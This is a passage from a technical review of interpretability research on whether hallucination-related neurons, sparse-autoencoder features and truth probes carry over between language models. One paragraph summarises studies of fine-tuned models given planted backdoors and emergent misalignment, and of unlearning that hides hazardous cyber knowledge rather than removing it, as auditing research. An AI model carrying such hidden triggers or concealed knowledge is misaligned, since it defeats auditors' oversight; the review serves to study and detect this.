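Two random lists of these lengths would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. That figure is easy to exceed, because the search is unlikely to pick neurons that are almost never active. But even if both searches could choose only from the same 1,000 neurons, the lists would share about 0.06 neurons by chance, so three shared neurons are not a coincidence.

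Fine-tuning seems to have reduced the overlap only slightly. Within Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists had a similarity of 0.29, and changing the model as well as the questions lowered it only to 0.23. But the lists are so short that a fourth shared neuron would have raised 0.23 to 0.33. A cleaner comparison would use the same questions for both models. Cavus and colleagues searched both models on TriviaQA but do not report how much those two lists overlap.

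They suggest that the recurring neurons point to a "partially-shared core mechanism", but acknowledge that each neuron may only stand in for a group of similar ones. Inheritance is enough to explain the overlap, because MedGemma started with Gemma's weights. Any neuron that fine-tuning left mostly unchanged would recur, whether or not a separately trained model would develop a similar one.

The shared neurons did not lead to a shared fix either. Cavus and colleagues switched off the two full lists of neurons, each of which includes all three shared ones, and accuracy fell slightly in both models. They did not switch off any of the three on its own.

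### What fine-tuning reuses

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, compared every neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Researchers had deliberately given each fine-tuned model a known fault. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and used the comparison to help an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

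This supports sharing a list of neurons within a lineage, but a reused neuron may respond to different inputs. In a model with a backdoor, for example, the trigger could switch on a neuron that used to respond to something else, and the neuron would still add the same output vector. An H-neuron could likewise keep its output vector but stop predicting errors, or start responding to text where turning it down does harm.

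Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So a change in a fine-tuned model's answers is poor evidence that the neurons behind the old answers are gone.

### Further training, compression and distillation

Developers do more to models than tune them on instructions, and the effect on a list of H-neurons depends on what they do.

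*Continued pretraining* keeps the neurons' numbering, as in the related models that Zhu and colleagues compared. It also teaches the model new facts, which changes which questions it gets wrong. The list would still point to the right neurons, but someone would have to check whether they still predicted errors.

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. It keeps every neuron and shifts the activations a little, so the same list of neurons should still apply, although a detector may need a new cut-off.

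*Pruning* makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Setting individual weights to zero leaves the neurons' numbering unchanged, but deleting whole neurons renumbers the ones that come after them. If 1,000 of the deleted neurons came before neuron 4,112 in its layer, that neuron becomes number 3,112, and anyone who scales "neuron 4,112" will change a different neuron without getting an error message. Comparing the two models' weights would recover the right number.

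*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 but started with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Its neurons therefore correspond to Llama's, and a list of neurons from its teacher would be useless. The workshop paper *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found a direction in the original Llama's residual stream that makes the distilled model backtrack (stop and revise its own reasoning). The result concerns a direction rather than a neuron, but it shows that useful internal structure can survive a large change in behaviour.

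H-neurons may not always survive fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that, for SAEs, transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. A developer who borrows a list of H-neurons should at least repeat the base-model test of Gao and colleagues on the new model, which requires a few hundred labelled answers but no new search for neurons.

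### Matching neurons between separately trained models

Researchers match the neurons of separately trained models by behaviour. The standard method comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). They studied small models with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, using five versions of each size that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and recorded every neuron's activation at every token.

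For neuron *i* in one model and neuron *j* in another, they computed the correlation

ρ(*i*, *j*) = E[(*vᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*)(*vⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*)] / (σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ*)

where *v* is a neuron's activation, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The best match for neuron *i* is whichever *j* gives the highest value.

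Some high correlations mean little. With tens of thousands of candidates, one will usually resemble neuron *i* to some extent. And if a whole layer responds to medical text, almost any mixture of its neurons will correlate with a medical neuron elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation. It turns the neurons into arbitrary mixtures that together hold the same information. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

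excess(*i*) = average over the other models of [best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a mixture]

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four models have correlations of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, which average 0.85, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.30. Its excess is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but they acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis.

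| Model | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% |

Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 universal neurons for GPT2-medium, which works out at 1.27%. GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, so size can't explain why one has three times the rate of the other. They chose models with the same design and training data to make universal neurons as likely as possible, and they treat the result as a rough bound on what to expect when models differ more.

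Neurons that had a close match in one model usually had one in all four. Best matches tended to be at a similar depth in the network. The universal neurons generally had simple functions. Some responded to a single letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, one was active in medical text, and one made the model less likely to write a number between 1700 and 2050. Most universal neurons were inactive most of the time but occasionally fired very strongly.

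Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. They compared one model with each of the other four separately, instead of averaging over all four, and varied the threshold.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
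| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, and over 80% of them were still universal at later ones. But the share of neurons that count as universal roughly halves with each step up in the threshold, so there is no clear cutoff between universal neurons and the rest.

Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the others changed them very little. Nandan and colleagues write that they ablated "all" the non-universal neurons, but the control was probably a smaller sample, because switching off about 94% of the feed-forward neurons is unlikely to have so little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights. Switching them off would therefore change predictions more than switching off average neurons, whether or not other models shared them.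 A fairer control would use non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

### How many H-neurons should have a counterpart

If H-neurons were an ordinary sample of neurons, they would have close matches in a separately trained model at these rates. Llama-3.3-70B has about 23 H-neurons, so at a rate of 1.2% the expected number of matches would be 23 × 0.012 ≈ 0.3, and the chance of finding none would be 0.988²³, or about 76%.

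| Model | H-neurons (approximate) | Expected matches at 1.2% | At 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 161 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 240 | 2.9 | 10.1 |

For half of a list of H-neurons to have matches in another model, H-neurons would have to be about 40 times as likely to have a match as the average neuron in GPT2-medium. This estimate is crude because it applies rates from small, old models with identical designs to large, modern models with different designs. It also treats H-neurons as a random sample, which they are not.

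The selection method could raise the rate at which the selected neurons recur in other models. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the weights, and a neuron with large CETT scores needs a smaller weight to change the prediction by the same amount. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, a step that Gao and colleagues do not describe, the method will favor neurons that output large vectors, as universal neurons tend to do.

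It could also push the rate down, because Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty partly to spare neurons that the model needs on TriviaQA. If universal neurons matter as much as Nandan and colleagues report, this tuning would tend to exclude them. A fix that did target universal neurons might be the easiest to share across models, but it might also do the most damage because it would change neurons the models need.

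### Neurons that regulate confidence

One group of universal neurons is an obvious candidate for involvement in hallucination. Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons that change the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. In 2024 Stolfo and colleagues reported neurons that regulate output confidence in several model families, so this function is not limited to GPT-2.

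These neurons act through the last step before the model scores its tokens, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that has almost no effect on any token's score, the stream gets longer, and the rescaling then shrinks everything in it, including the parts that do affect the scores. For example, if two tokens would score 4 and 2 without the neuron, the first would have a probability of 88% (ignoring all other tokens). If the neuron doubles the length of the stream, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%, so the model is less confident in the first token but still ranks it highest.

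A neuron that is active when the model is unsure would probably predict errors well, so the search for H-neurons could easily select one. It would also be more likely than most neurons to have a counterpart in other models, because every language model needs some way to spread probability across several tokens. But turning it down would only make the model more confident in the token it already preferred. The H-neurons most likely to recur could therefore be among the least useful for correcting answers.

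This is speculation until someone looks at the output vectors. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues report checking whether any of their neurons work this way. The check would be quick because it requires only the model's weights.

### Why a correlation test could miss a true counterpart

Gao and colleagues found H-neurons in three model families but did not try to match individual neurons across them. Cavus and colleagues tested only Gemma models and write that any claim about other architectures would need tests on Llama, Qwen or Mistral models. Neither study provides evidence that an H-neuron in one family has a counterpart in another.

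Applying the test from GPT-2 to H-neurons would not be straightforward. Different families split text into different tokens, so researchers would have to compare activations over whole words or answers. There is also a problem of sign. In a gated layer, reversing both the up vector and the output vector of a neuron leaves its contribution unchanged:

σ(*g*·*x*) × (−*u*·*x*) × (−*d*) = σ(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*) × *d*

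However, the activation changes sign, so two neurons could do exactly the same thing and have a correlation of −1. A search for the highest correlation would miss them. Gurnee and colleagues did not face this problem because neurons in GPT-2 have no separate gate. A search in modern models should use the absolute value of the correlation.

The most serious difficulty concerns what an H-neuron is supposed to detect. A comma neuron should fire at the same places in every model because the commas are in the text. A neuron that signals a model's own ignorance should fire on whatever that model doesn't know, and two models don't know different things. Suppose two models each get 40 of the same 100 questions wrong, with 25 of those errors in common. Each has a neuron that is 1 when its own model is wrong and 0 otherwise. The two neurons do exactly the same job, yet their correlation is

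(0.25 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375

which is below the threshold for a universal neuron even before subtracting the baseline. A pair of neurons that respond to obscure names would correlate much better, because the names are the same for both models. The standard test is thus biased towards neurons that track the question and against neurons that track the model.

It would be useful to compare the paired neurons only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If both neurons are active on those questions, they respond to something about the question. If each is active only when its own model is wrong, they both track their own model's errors, which is the similarity that matters for hallucination.

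### The return to neurons in 2026

Several studies from late 2026 argue that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. If so, researchers could match neurons across models by comparing what they do as well as when they fire.

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more formally. Given only a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description restored 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. An AI agent could also use the descriptions to write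 text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

To look for counterparts with these tools, researchers could describe an H-neuron in Llama, write text that strongly activates it, feed that text to Qwen and see which neurons respond. They could then use the circuit tracing that Arora and colleagues developed for neurons to check whether later layers in the two models use these neurons' signals in the same way. The models don't need to number their neurons the same way or have residual streams of the same width.

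When looking for a neuron's counterpart in another model, what the neuron outputs matters as much as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron did not mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so a neuron's output is usually simpler than the list of its inputs. They also found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it matters less whether a counterpart is at exactly the same depth.

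None of this shows that the same neurons exist in different models. Cammarata reports that the share of neurons with one main function is similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, but two models could each have 90% such neurons and the functions could still differ. Tigges and colleagues ran their detailed tests on a single model.

Cammarata's own work on image models gives a reason to doubt that neurons match one-to-one across models. Among versions of one network that differed 300-fold in size, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Suppose one general neuron corresponds to five specific ones, each active on a fifth of the occasions when the general one is. If all six are rarely active and either on or off, the general neuron's correlation with each of the five is about √(1/5), or 0.45. That is too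 low to pass the test for a universal neuron, even though the five together reproduce the general neuron exactly.

Larger language models may spread the same work across more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about twenty times as many in total. If one H-neuron in a small model corresponds to a group in a large one, turning down only the best match would leave most of the group active.

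## Whether learned features and truth directions match better

Two models could make things up in the same way even if none of their neurons match. For example, both might refuse when a name is unfamiliar but invent an answer when the name is familiar and the fact is missing. Researchers look for such shared mechanisms by comparing SAE features and other directions in the residual stream, each of which can combine the output of many neurons.

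### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) sorted names by how much a model could recall about them. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

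They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name, and scored every feature by

separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

Each feature got a separate score for players, films, cities and songs, and its final score was the lowest of the four, so the top feature had to work for all four types. A feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.6 for players, the difference between the two shares, but if it scores 0.1 for songs, its final score can't be above 0.1. Subtracting in the opposite order finds the best feature for known names. The same search worked in Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different project, and in each model the best features were in the middle layers.

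As a check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The difference has the expected sign in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was inactive for almost half of the songs, even though the songs were almost certainly unfamiliar to the model.

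Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat versions of the models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to nearly 100% on questions about unknown names and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the unknown-name direction raised refusals, but the known-name direction did not lower them.

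The SAEs came from the base model, yet their directions changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses a mechanism from pretraining. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that H-neuron detectors still work in base models. Both results concern a single lineage, so they don't show that separately trained models share the mechanism.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

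In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a more interpretable substitute for its feed-forward layers with 30 million features, and traced which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a given prompt.

When Anthropic asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it had no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. Features that are active on almost any user's question switch this group on, so the model refuses by default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

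Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The model can also give a wrong answer without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. This suggests that recognizing Karpathy's name switched off the refusal even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

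The evidence comes from a few prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues write that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to push the features much higher than their normal activity. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not cause a refusal, so the circuit they describe is incomplete.

### The same function, with different connections

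Lindsey and colleagues say their results support those of Ferrando and colleagues. The mechanisms are similar in that each model has a signal for familiar names that affects whether it answers. But neither group matched a feature in Claude to one in Gemma or Llama, and the signal seems to connect to refusal differently. Claude refuses unless the signal suppresses refusal, while Gemma 2 2B answers most questions about unknown names.

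Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on twelve models from four families and found a familiarity signal in every family: the probes could tell real Polish names from invented ones. For real names, the correlation between a probe's score and the popularity of the name's Wikipedia page depended on the model's training. It was 0.28 to 0.57 in models with extra training on Polish text and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish raised it from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Brzezinka notes that similar scores from separately trained probes don't establish a shared representation.

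Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested how much the unknown-name feature affects refusals at the strengths it normally reaches. They first repeated the original steering in Gemma 2 2B, which pushes the stream by about twice its own length, and refusals on unknown names rose from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a high value within its normal range, refusals rose by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The published feature can force a refusal when steered strongly, but it seems to play little part in the model's ordinary refusals.

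A single SAE feature might capture the signal badly, so Che and Li also tested a direction that requires no SAE, the average difference between activations on unknown and known names. They paired questions about known and unknown names and measured how much more often the model refused the unknown ones. Then they copied the direction's value from the unknown name into the known-name question ("installing" it), or the other way round ("removing" it). The table shows their results, converted to percentage points of refusal.

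| Model | Normal gap in refusals | Effect of installing | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | +39.8 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | +7.5 | −16.9 |

Installing the signal almost reproduces the full gap in Llama but not in Gemma, while removing it has a much larger effect in Gemma. A fix that makes a model more cautious by strengthening this signal might therefore work in Llama and do little in Gemma. The choice of layer could explain part of this difference. Che and Li used layer 15 in both models, but Llama has 32 layers and Gemma 26, so they may have intervened at different stages of the computation. Other parts of Llama might also compensate when the signal is missing at one token.

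### Detecting an invented name and refusing to answer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that accurate detection did not give control over behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones from layer 5 onwards. But adding the average difference between the two groups to the residual stream made the model refuse less. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the groups had no effect on behaviour. That is more neurons than any of Gao and colleagues' H-neuron lists contains, though all 500 are in one layer.

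Galeone and colleagues also argue that the separation has the same geometry in different families. They built a "detection" direction and a "refusal" direction from each model's output vectors for hand-picked words. In four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the cosine between the two directions was always between 0.12 and 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

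The choice of words could explain most of this agreement. Both directions favour "I" and oppose "The", and they treat "It" in opposite ways. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction averages four. If every word's vector had the same length and were perpendicular to the others, the overlap alone would give

cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

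A cosine of about 0.12 in every model is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The models also responded differently to questions about invented things. Llama-3.2-1B refused all of them, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refused about 40%, and Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70%. Each model also needed its own steering strength, which was 15 for Gemma, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

Differences in refusal rates can distort comparisons of models' self-knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, its Llama model refused 62.9% of the time and its Qwen model 1.7%. The paper counted refusals as errors for its probes. With refusals excluded, the Llama probe still beat a baseline that used only the question's text by 20.8 points, down from 24.9, so most of its advantage came from telling right answers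 from wrong ones.

SAE features may not improve detection over an ordinary probe. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search in Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, and the probe reached 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Matching features between models

To find out whether two models have the same feature, researchers have to match features between the models, as they do with neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity on the same text correlated best with its own. They dropped features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose two features had no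 word in common among their most activating tokens, and cases in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

They then compared how the paired features are arranged, using the direction that each feature adds to the stream. SVCCA reduces each model's set of directions to its main components, finds combinations of these that correlate between the models, and averages the correlations. RSA tests whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Neither measure changes if one model's space is rotated.

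SVCCA was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. The two models therefore share some structure, but the distances between features agree much less. SVCCA between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B at a late layer was 0.3 on the 7% of pairs that remained.

These scores cover only features that have a plausible partner, because the filters remove the rest. The main comparisons also stay within a model family, since the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Lan and colleagues separately examined topics such as emotions, countries and the calendar. These are easy cases because they are in the text whichever model processes it, like the commas that some universal neurons respond to. High scores for them are therefore little reason to expect unknown-name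 features to match, since those depend on what each model knows.

### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's features depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, changing only the random seed. They paired features one-to-one between SAEs to maximize their similarity, once using the directions the features read and once using the directions they write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

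In the small model Pythia-160M, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Adding more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were still meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

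This is the main objection to comparing models through SAEs, and the unstable lists of H-neurons have the same problem. A 30% overlap between SAEs on Gemma and Llama would not be evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs trained on the same model may overlap no more than that. If a search doesn't find Gemma's unknown-name feature in Llama, the SAE may have missed it. Repeating the search with SAEs trained with several seeds on each model would show how often this happens.

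The problem is less severe for older SAEs that use an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among these than among TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active at a time. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection Ferrando and colleagues used for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. Matches between SAEs in that collection could therefore look better than they would with independent seeds, at least between layers of one model. The average difference that Che and Li used doesn't depend on an SAE's seed, so the shared seed can't explain the contrast they found between Gemma and Llama.

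### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. It reads the activations of both models on the same text, turns them into a single list of active features, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Every feature has one output direction per model. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains, the two models can have residual streams of different lengths. Researchers usually judge whether a feature is shared by

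relative norm = ‖*d*ᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

where *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are the feature's output directions in models A and B. A value near 1 means that only A uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only B does, and a value near 0.5 means that both do.

However, training favors features that help rebuild both models at once, so a standard crosscoder tends to find shared features even where the models differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared and 910 as belonging only to the mixture-of-experts model, but some of the "shared" features had exactly opposite directions in the two models. The relative norm can't detect this because it uses only lengths. The directions (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have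 length 3, so their relative norm is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, the same as for two identical directions.

Crosscoders give clearer results when the models share a lineage. In 2025 Minder and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found three groups of features, one shared and one specific to each model. The mixture-of-experts comparison did not produce such clear groups. Crosscoders are therefore least reliable for comparing separately trained models with different designs, which is the comparison that matters most here. A crosscoder feature for unknown names would be convincing only if amplifying it made both models refuse more often.

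### A common direction for truth

Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. This signal differs from familiarity, since a model can recognize Karpathy's name and still credit him with the wrong paper. A truth direction could work across subjects within one model, or it could have a counterpart in other models. Most of the evidence is about whether it works across subjects.

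In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a line in Llama models, and that probes trained on one topic often worked on others. But such probes can fail on sentences with "not". In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. In simplified form, a statement moves the activations by

τ*g* + τ*pn*

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *p* is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one, *g* is the general truth direction, and *n* is a direction whose effect reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences learns *g* + *n*. On negated sentences its score is

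τ(*g* − *n*) · (*g* + *n*) = τ(‖*g*‖² − ‖*n*‖²)

If *n* has length 2 and *g* has length 1, a true negated sentence scores −3 and a false one scores 3, so the probe misclassifies every negated sentence. This fits the reversed scores that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found in early layers. In the middle layers, where the same kind of probe works on negated sentences, *g* would have to be longer than *n*.

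Training probes on more varied data helps isolate the general direction. In 2024 Liu and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets to look for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", and found that the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for single domains scored above 0.95 on their own data, but one trained on a special kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. A direction that works across domains can therefore exist even when narrow probes fail to transfer, which weakens Azizian and colleagues' conclusion that there is no universal geometry of truth. But success on the training domains doesn't show that the probe would work on a new one. Bhandari and colleagues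 also cite tests in which truth probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typos.

Better models may have more general truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes generalized on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe only had to do better than chance.

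The evidence across models is more indirect. Bürger and colleagues found their two directions in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes succeed and fail on similar pairs of domains in an 8B and a 70B Llama. These results show that the method transfers and that models organize true and false statements in similar ways. Because both studies fitted new probes for each model, they don't show that one model's truth direction would work in another.

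Chat training can also change this organization. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in both the Llama and Qwen families, probes transfer better between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies (false statements that please the user) in base models than in chat models. Two developers who start with similar base models could therefore end up with chat models that need different detectors for the same kind of falsehood.

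### Do better models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If this were true of fabrication, fixes might become easier to transfer between models with each new generation.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence was neighbour overlap. Suppose we take 1,000 texts and find the ten that each of two models places closest to a given text. If the two lists have six texts in common, the overlap is 60%. Huh and colleagues found that overlap grows as models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

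Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the trend comes from how researchers measure it. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the larger models have more chances to score high by luck. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the scores expected by chance. Neighbour overlap, which measures whether models agree on which texts are close together, still grew with size. The growth in measures of overall similarity, which also depend on how far apart the texts are, largely disappeared.

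Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can also remove real growth in overall similarity. It is therefore still unclear whether whole representations converge, but the finding that they agree about close neighbours has withstood the criticism so far.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a problem that matters more for hallucination. Models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and they were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were also more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a standard similarity scale), so some of the similarity comes from shared design rather than from learning about the same world.

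A familiarity signal arises mostly as a model processes its input, which may be why researchers find one in so many models. Whether the model then refuses or makes something up depends on later layers and on how its developer trained it. Even if models converge in how they represent inputs, each would still have its own gaps in knowledge. Two models could both represent Polish writers close together and still differ on which ones they know anything about, as the results for Polish-trained models suggest. For now, the convergence hypothesis gives some reason to expect similar warning signs in different models, but little reason to expect the same intervention to prevent fabrication in all of them.

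## Carrying a probe or steering vector from one model to another

If two models represent the world in similar ways, a detector or fix built for one might work on the other. Researchers have tried applying a detector unchanged to another model's activations, having one model read another's text, and translating between two models' activations. The results are easy to confuse, but success with one approach is little evidence that the others work.

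### The same width, different coordinates

Deng and colleagues trained three standard types of detector on each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, using a mix of questions from seven benchmarks on facts, maths, code and tool use. They then tested each detector unchanged on the other two models, which was possible because the three models' residual-stream vectors have the same length. Every type worked well on the model it was trained on but dropped to about chance on the other two.

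Equal length only makes the arithmetic possible. There is no reason to expect the 17th number in one model's stream to mean the same as the 17th in another's. As with neurons, a developer could reorder the numbers in the stream, and rearrange the matrices that read and write them to match, without changing the model's output.

Suppose model A's residual stream has two numbers. The first is 2 before a wrong answer and −2 before a right one, and the second is noise. A probe with weights (1, 0) detects every error. If model B holds the same information in the opposite order, that probe reads only the noise, and its AUROC is 0.5. Real models spread the signal over many positions, but the problem is the same. If both streams had 4,096 numbers and B's were a random rotation of A's, the cosine between A's probe and the correct direction in B would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

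The detectors might also have failed because the models make different mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested standard detectors on a benchmark left out of training. The detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 on a new model family. They had therefore learned something about errors that carried over to new questions but not to a new model family. Deng and colleagues caution that the training data also differed between the two tests.

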